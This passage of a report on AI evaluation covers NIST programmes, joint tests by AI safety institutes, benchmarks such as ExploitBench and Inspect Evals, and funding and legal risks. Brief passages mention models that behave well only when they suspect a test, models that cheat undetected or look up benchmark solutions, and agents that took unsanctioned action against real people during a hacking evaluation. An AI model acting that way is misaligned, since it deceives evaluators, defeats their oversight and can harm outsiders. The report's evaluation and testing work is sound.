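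*NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes two ways to participate. An organisation with its own data can submit a dataset and a task, and NIST reports how well leading models do on it. A developer can submit a model and learn how it performs on several datasets and how it compares with competitors. NIST supplies common datasets and scoring methods, and keeps the test data from anyone who might train a model on it. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, this should make the results more objective than those of ordinary public benchmarks.

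Any organisation or researcher that accepts the rules can take part, so developers of open-weight models seem to be eligible on the same terms as others. Bordoloi does not explain whether developers hand over their weights or give NIST access to a hosted service, and that choice determines whether the terms are equal in practice. If NIST runs submitted weights on its own machines, developers of closed models have to trust it with their most valuable files, while open-weight developers give up nothing. If developers host their own models, small groups may struggle to pay for the servers, and NIST has to send its private questions to machines it does not control.

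NIST could avoid the second problem for open-weight models by downloading them. It would then have to choose the hardware, precision and settings, and a mistake could lower a model's score. A reasonable safeguard for both sides would be to let the developer check the setup on a few harmless examples before the private test.

The programme is unlikely to reveal much about dangerous abilities, since its first tasks concern scientific and public-safety images. It could still help a hospital or police force see how an open-weight model compares with a closed one on data neither model was trained on.

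### The International Network's joint tests

The network's members have also tested models together, often using open-weight models because every institute could run them. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes carried out the first exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and whether it made up facts when answering questions about a text.

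In a second exercise, in 2025, the institutes tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the reliability of AI judges, compared with human reviewers, also varied.

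On 17 July 2025, AISI announced a third exercise, this time on agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The institutes used both open-weight and closed models and focused more on problems with the test methods than on the models' scores.

These exercises use the model mainly to compare testing methods. If two institutes run the same weights on the same questions and get 80% and 75%, the difference must come from chance or from how they ran the model or scored its answers. With a closed model, the difference could also come from the developer updating the service between tests.

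The institutes could choose Llama 3.1 405B for a joint exercise because it was available and convenient, even if a newer model was more dangerous. A risk assessor has to choose the model that people are likely to misuse, try hard to bring out its abilities and decide whether the result is acceptable. An open-weight model's inclusion in a joint exercise therefore does not mean that it has passed a safety test.

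The exercises can still improve later assessments. CAISI could have reused the second exercise's prompts on GLM-5.2 to test whether the model also refuses when prompted in Kiswahili or Telugu.

### Agreed practices and open questions

The network has twice set out what its members agree on and what they don't yet know. According to AISI, it did so in February 2026, shortly before the AI summit in India, and again on 23 July, after a meeting in Seoul. The July guidance on automated tests came out of this work.

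One of the network's strictest rules is to keep the questions used for adjusting a test separate from those used for the final score. It suggests using 70–80% of the questions to improve the prompts and settings, and saving 20–30% for the reported result. Otherwise an evaluator may find settings that happen to suit those questions and overestimate the model. The rule is hard to apply to a small benchmark. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, so the final score would be based on only 8 to 12 of them. The network accepts that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more.

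It also recommends preregistration, which means writing down and approving the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before testing begins. CAISI came close to this when it committed to its benchmarks before evaluating V4 Pro.

The July guidance leaves three questions open, including whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice and which steps an evaluator with little money should put first. These two matter for open-weight models because anyone can test them, and many of the people who do will have small budgets. Answers would also help a public body that wanted to test a large sample of altered copies.

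The third question is how to tell when a model recognises a test but does not say so. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would get a misleadingly good result. Open weights may make this easier to study, because researchers can compare the model's internal calculations during a test with those during ordinary use. The network has not yet agreed on a method.

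## How open developer communities take part in setting benchmarks

NIST and the International Network advise evaluators on how to run benchmarks, but people outside government do much of the work of writing the benchmarks and the software that runs them. They also run their own tests, comment on official drafts and occasionally help decide what governments test. Open developers (people who build or modify open-weight models or write open-source software) have the most influence on the testing software and the least on the choice of what to test.

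### Who wrote the benchmarks for GLM-5.2

CAISI used nine benchmarks to measure the abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and its report identifies who made each one.

| Benchmark | Author | Source of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University | Known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | CAISI | A hacking practice site developed at Arizona State University |
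| PortBench | CAISI | Private |
| SWE-Bench Verified | OpenAI | Problems reported in 12 open-source projects |
| FrontierScience | OpenAI | Science olympiad problems |
| GPQA-Diamond | Researchers at New York University | Questions written by specialists |
| SMT 2025, OTIS-AIME 2025 and PUMaC 2024 | CAISI | Student mathematics competitions |

No group of open-model developers wrote any of the nine benchmarks. CAISI wrote five, OpenAI wrote two and university researchers wrote two. CAISI took the tasks for four of its five from outside government. Open-source programmers contributed indirectly, because SWE-Bench Verified consists of problems reported in their projects.

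Benchmark authors have a lot of influence because their choice of tasks determines what a high score means. OpenAI wrote two of the benchmarks on which CAISI compares OpenAI's models with Chinese ones, which is a little awkward, but there is no sign that this distorted the results. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by four to six points on OpenAI's two benchmarks and by 36 on CAISI's own PortBench.

Older outside benchmarks still affect the results. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can exploit real flaws in web applications, and CAISI uses its scores to place newer models on the same scale as older ones. Governments can also pay for new tests. In November 2024, AISI offered a bounty for tests of dangerous abilities and for agent scaffolds.

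### How ExploitBench reached three governments

Lee and Brumley published their preprint on ExploitBench on 15 May 2026. They released the code and test environments as open source and put transcripts of the public models' attempts on Hugging Face. CAISI could therefore use the benchmark without a contract. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, dated 8 July, included ExploitBench results 54 days after the preprint.

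The design made the benchmark easy to adopt. Each of the 41 flaws comes in its own container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Every model gets the same six tools, including one that runs commands and one that submits an attack for grading. Lee and Brumley specified the exact version of every software component, so someone who rebuilds the environment years later should get the same behaviour. A program grades the attacks, so an institute doesn't need experts or another AI model to judge them.

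CAISI rewrote the benchmark in Inspect, the open-source testing software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute later used the benchmark, so two researchers' choice of flaws shaped how three governments describe the hacking ability of Chinese open-weight models. The institutes still decided which models to test, how many attempts to allow and how to count the results, and those decisions changed the scores considerably.

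Once the code was public, other people could improve it. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, packaged Lee and Brumley's benchmark for Inspect, and apparently did so separately from CAISI. Its version has two main setups. One stays close to the original and gives a model zero if it finishes without calling the grader. The recommended setup reports an error instead, because a missing grade may mean that the software failed.

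That change addresses the fault that misled the Japanese institute when GLM-5.3 often failed to call the scoring tool. With the recommended setup, the institute would have seen a long list of errors instead of a very low average.

People with no official role have also run ExploitBench. *Independent ExploitBench Results*, a collection on Hugging Face, includes scores, transcripts and records of the models' tool use. No government assessment is known to rely on the collection, but an outsider who doubts an official score can compare that score with these runs and read what the models did.

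### How Inspect accepts outside work

AISI released Inspect in May 2024. A test in Inspect consists mainly of a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them, and a scorer. Inspect runs the tasks and keeps a detailed log. It works with closed models through their developers' services and with open-weight models on the evaluator's own machines, so an evaluator can give both kinds the same test.

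Inspect had more than 50 contributors in November 2024, when Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* introduced a public collection of tests for it. By June 2026, Inspect had more than 240 contributors, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. The count includes everyone equally, whether they fixed a single bug or wrote a major feature, so it doesn't show who shapes the software.

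Organisations also build on Inspect. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, runs its evaluations on it and contributes code. UK AISI lists add-ons from Anthropic, Hugging Face and several smaller groups. Hugging Face's add-on, Evaljobs, lets people run tests on the company's processors and share the results.

Contributors to testing software can change every score through their decisions about time limits, error handling and how an agent calls its tools, even though they don't choose the questions. Bug reports from users of the public collection have also helped guide the development of Inspect itself, according to Art O'Cathain, an AISI engineer quoted by Arcadia Impact.

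The collection, Inspect Evals, is a separate project that AISI founded with Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. Arcadia Impact managed it for AISI. It held more than 70 tests by July 2025, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* by Abbas, Waggoner and Olive. By 2026 it had more than 120, divided into over 200 tasks, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*.

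Official testers use some of this code. CAISI based its version of the hacking benchmark Cybench on the public copy in Inspect Evals, an AISI researcher told Arcadia Impact. CAISI also used the Inspect version of FrontierScience to test GLM-5.2. Other testers use the collection to check that they have set up a new model correctly. The check is particularly useful for open-weight models, which evaluators often have to run themselves.

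### Stricter rules for contributors

Until May 2026, outsiders could submit the code for a new test, and the maintainers reviewed it before adding it to the collection. This became unmanageable as the collection grew. Tests needed conflicting versions of other software, and thorough reviews took so long that they discouraged contributors.

Since 8 May, authors have kept their tests in their own repositories and listed them in Inspect Evals by submitting a short file. To be listed, a test must use Inspect, label its tasks in the standard way, include a standard installation file and fix the versions of any outside data. Most quality checks now warn users about problems instead of blocking the test. Tests are therefore easier to list, but a listing is weaker evidence that a test works.

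The rules for changing existing tests have become stricter. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), the notes to a September release, limits code changes to people the maintainers have approved in advance. Anyone else can report a fault and upload logs that show it. An open-model developer who finds that a test misreads a model's answers can still get the test fixed, but has to persuade a maintainer first.

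Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* also gives priority to tests from major AI companies, credible academic groups and well-known evaluation organisations. The maintainers generally don't accept an individual's test that nobody else has published or adopted, and they prefer tests with results from at least one leading model. These are sensible ways to keep out bad tests, but they favour people backed by an institution. The guide's examples of major companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, all best known for closed models.

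Developer communities can also take part through UK AISI's *Evals*, a catalogue of tests that run in Inspect, including some from a separate package called Inspect Harbor. One of the Inspect Harbor tests, CodeSkills-Bench, has 23 programming tasks and comes from a single developer's GitHub account. The catalogue also lists BigCodeBench, 1,140 Python tasks from BigCode, an open research collaboration. Being listed makes a test easy for a government to run, but doesn't mean any government has chosen it.

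### EleutherAI's harness and Hugging Face's leaderboards

EleutherAI, the non-profit that helped to write *Deep Ignorance*, maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, testing software that is older than Inspect and popular with people who train open models. On a multiple-choice question, the software can compare the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers instead of having the model write one. This method can test a model that has not yet been trained to chat, but it requires more access than many closed services give.

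Hugging Face used EleutherAI's evaluation harness for its Open LLM Leaderboard, which it closed in 2025. Anyone could submit an open model, and Hugging Face ran the same tests on every submission and published the ranking. Small developers got free computing and a way to be noticed, but they also had a reason to tune their models to the leaderboard's questions, which were public.

Both projects greatly influenced open developers, but they do not seem to have contributed to government testing. No government assessment of an open-weight model is known to have used either one. The projects mainly measured general ability, whereas governments are more interested in hacking, weapons and safeguards. Hugging Face has contributed to official testing in a more basic way, by hosting the GLM-5.2 weights that CAISI downloaded.

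### AILuminate and the OpenMined agreement

MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes AI benchmarks, runs a safety test called AILuminate. The test has 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of harm, and an AI evaluator judges whether a model's answers are acceptable. Paid suppliers wrote the first set of prompts. MLCommons (2026) plans to let members of the public write prompts too, once they have completed documented stages of qualification. It compares the plan to Wikimedia's tiers of trust.

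The plan would let outsiders help write a private test, which is rare. MLCommons was still building the system in 2026, so it is too early to judge how many volunteers will qualify. Companies already have a say through the benchmark's working group, whose participants include Anthropic and Amazon, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

AILuminate's known government links are mainly with Singapore. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* describes a partnership with the AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's government set up, on common safety tests. There is no sign that CAISI or AISI has used AILuminate to assess open-weight models.

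CAISI works more directly with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for analysing data its owners won't share. On 27 March 2026, CAISI (2026) announced a research agreement with OpenMined on tests in which the model, the data or the questions must stay secret. The agreement covers research into methods, and CAISI has not announced an assessment that uses them.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an August pilot that tested a small Google model inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents neither side can inspect. Google supplied the model and the evaluators supplied the prompts, but the enclave hid the model's weights from the evaluators and the prompts from Google.

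OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI evaluated the model with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and that Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. More than 400 people have contributed to PySyft, the software that coordinated the test. The pilot used sets of prompts, so it doesn't show whether the method would work for a hacking test in which an agent uses many tools for hours.

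An enclave would be more useful in the weeks before an open-weight model is published than afterwards, when an evaluator can download the model and doesn't need one. Moonshot AI or Z.ai could have used an enclave to let a foreign government test unreleased weights without handing them over. A community group could also use one to let a government run a private benchmark without revealing the questions.

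### DualChem, a benchmark made by contract

On 28 October 2026, the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with the US centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the two had announced their partnership in February 2025, under the same type of research agreement that CAISI later signed with OpenMined. Scale asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

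DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses. Experts selected the questions, reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them, and Scale keeps them private. Scale tested about 30 models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use.

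This benchmark could fill two gaps in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which did not cover dangerous chemistry or check whether answers to sensitive biology questions were correct. It could also measure the knowledge available from an open-weight model after someone has removed its refusals.

Open developers had no visible part in DualChem. A company under contract wrote it, and outsiders can't inspect the questions or run the test. Lee and Brumley chose their own subject and released a benchmark that CAISI decided to use. Scale had a government partner from the beginning, but took about 20 months to produce its first benchmark. Private contracts are probably the better method when the questions could help someone make a weapon. Secrecy is less useful when the questions cover software flaws that are already public.

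The table shows which projects governments are known to have used.

| Project | Who can take part | Known use by governments |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Anyone can run or adapt the code | Direct: American, British and Japanese assessments |
| Inspect | More than 240 contributors so far | Direct: AISI's and CAISI's tests run on it |
| Inspect Evals | Anyone can submit a listing; only approved people can change the code | Direct: CAISI's Cybench and FrontierScience tests |
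| EleutherAI's harness and Hugging Face's leaderboard | Open-model developers | None known in assessments of open-weight models |
| AILuminate | Working-group members, with public authors planned | Indirect: partnership in Singapore |
| OpenMined's PySyft | More than 400 contributors so far | Singapore's pilot, and research with CAISI |
| DualChem | Scale AI and its experts | Made with the US centre for government use |

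### Comments on NIST's drafts

Anyone can comment on a NIST draft, so this is the most open way to take part, though also the hardest to trace. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes drafts and some deadlines, but it doesn't show how many comments came from open-model developers and how many from closed laboratories, or link changes in a document to comments.

Such a change is most likely to appear in the second draft of AI 800-1, which followed a round of comments on the first and contains advice for developers who publish their weights. The list includes no revised version of AI 800-2, the draft on benchmark testing. Even in AI 800-1, readers can't tell from the wording alone whether an open developer, a closed laboratory or NIST's own staff prompted a change. NIST could solve this problem by publishing a table of who requested what and how NIST responded.

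Some organisations can do more than submit written comments. In December 2025, CAISI invited members of the International Network and representatives of industry and technical organisations to San Diego, during the NeurIPS machine learning conference. They discussed best practices and open questions in automated testing, and NIST reported that a preliminary consensus emerged. Attendees at such meetings can answer objections and learn what officials are considering, but volunteers with no employer to pay for the trip are less likely to be there.

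Open developers can still comment on NIST's draft about measuring uplift. They could explain, for example, how hard it is for a beginner to find and run a copy of a model that doesn't refuse requests.

### Who decides what to test

Governments mostly choose which risks and models to test and when to publish. CAISI selected the benchmarks for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and open developers have no known vote on what it tests next. The White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the August framework, although Nvidia attended.

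NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme could give outsiders a little more say, because a hospital or a volunteer group could submit its own dataset and task. NIST wants the programme to cover open-source models and eventually hundreds of tasks and datasets (NIST, 2026). The programme launched in July with three tests and results from one model. In the early phases, NIST will choose datasets partly for how easy they are to add, which may exclude groups that can't prepare their data professionally.

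Open developer communities have more power over decisions that governments don't control. They can test a model that CAISI has not tested, publish the results and make the next evaluator's job easier. An American open-weight model would be a good candidate, because NIST lists no report devoted to one.

### Private questions or public ones

When a benchmark is public, people can find its mistakes. Arcadia Impact mentions problems with the quality of SWE-bench's data, which researchers could find because they could read the tasks. Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench in the same way. If one of its hidden test cases rejected a correct program, models would lose points and no open developer could find out why.

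Developers can train on public benchmark questions, deliberately or by accident. MLCommons cites BenchRisk, a framework for judging benchmarks, which scored 26 of them on how long they are likely to stay useful. The median score was 5 out of 100. MLCommons's own benchmark, AILuminate, scored 75, partly because its official prompts are secret and it has spares to replace old ones. MLCommons has an interest in publicising that result, but the low median is consistent with CAISI's finding that models looked up solutions to Cybench tasks online.

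ExploitBench has the same weakness, since its patches and transcripts are public. The random numbers in its grader stop a model from faking success, but they don't show whether the model worked out an attack or remembered it.

A benchmark's makers can make some questions public and keep the rest hidden. MLCommons says it had more than twice as many prompts written as it needed, then divided them into a public practice test and a hidden official one. It offers a small demonstration set as a free download and the full practice set on request.

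The split also helps detect contamination. Suppose two sets of 1,000 questions are equally difficult, and a model gets 90% right on the public set and 80% on the hidden one. Chance would usually produce a gap of no more than about three points, so the model has probably seen some of the public questions or very similar ones. With 41 questions in each set, chance could produce a gap of about 15 points, so a 10-point gap would prove little. The method suits large question sets much better than a benchmark like ExploitBench.

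A small benchmark could use fresh tasks. Researchers keep finding flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that ExploitBench uses, so ExploitBench could add flaws that became public after a model's training ended. The grading software could stay much the same and open to inspection, but experts would have to keep preparing new flaws as tasks.

Evaluators could also publish questions when they retire them. Outsiders would then learn, a year or two late, whether the test had been fair, and the question writers would have a reason to be careful. Publishing the most dangerous biology and chemistry questions would be unwise. A government could instead let a few vetted outsiders review those in private, including someone who regularly runs open-weight models and would recognise a faulty setup.

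### Money, computing power and legal risk

The maintainers of Inspect Evals ran short of money while governments were relying on their work. In autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact expected £53,000 from AISI for three months, enough to employ the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff. It had requested enough for three, so it asked private donors for another $50,000, which they provided.

The shortage affected official testers. Six people at AISI and two at CAISI gave detailed feedback that September. Users reported tests that crashed, tools that malfunctioned and models that cheated undetected. Arcadia Impact warned that it didn't have enough staff to fix such problems in advance. Many developers had written their code for a research paper and never expected a government to use it before a model's release. Steady public funding for maintenance would probably improve official tests more cheaply than commissioning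 new benchmarks.

Computing power is a separate problem. The testing software needs only fairly modest hardware. Generality Labs recommends about 100 gigabytes of free disk space, and most tests need only half a gigabyte of memory, though some need 32. Running the model is more expensive, because a volunteer who wants to test one as large as GLM-5.3 has to rent hardware or pay a host. The Japanese institute estimates that one attempt at each ExploitBench flaw costs $679, so ten attempts at each, as in Anthropic's tests, would cost about $6,800. Closed models can cost much more. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by a wide margin but "costs a fortune".

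Better statistical methods can reduce the cost of testing. AISI's open-source tool optstop continues testing only where the result is still uncertain. Governments could also give volunteers time on public computers, much as Hugging Face in effect provided computing time when it ran its leaderboard.

Legal risk is harder to remove. A safety test may involve thousands of harmful requests, which look like abuse to a closed model's provider. MLCommons has agreements with providers that allow it to send such requests, and it believes no academic benchmark has similar agreements. A volunteer without one could lose their account halfway through a test. Running an open-weight model at home avoids this, because no provider monitors the requests.

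Hacking tests are dangerous wherever the model runs. During a routine evaluation at AISI in 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A volunteer whose test went wrong in the same way could face a police investigation or a lawsuit without government lawyers to defend them. Generality Labs' version of ExploitBench cuts its containers off from the network by default and won't start until the operator acknowledges the risks. These precautions make an accident less likely, but they don't protect the volunteer from the legal consequences if one happens. Governments could offer approved volunteers a secure place to run such tests, along with written permission and clear rules on who is liable if an agent escapes.
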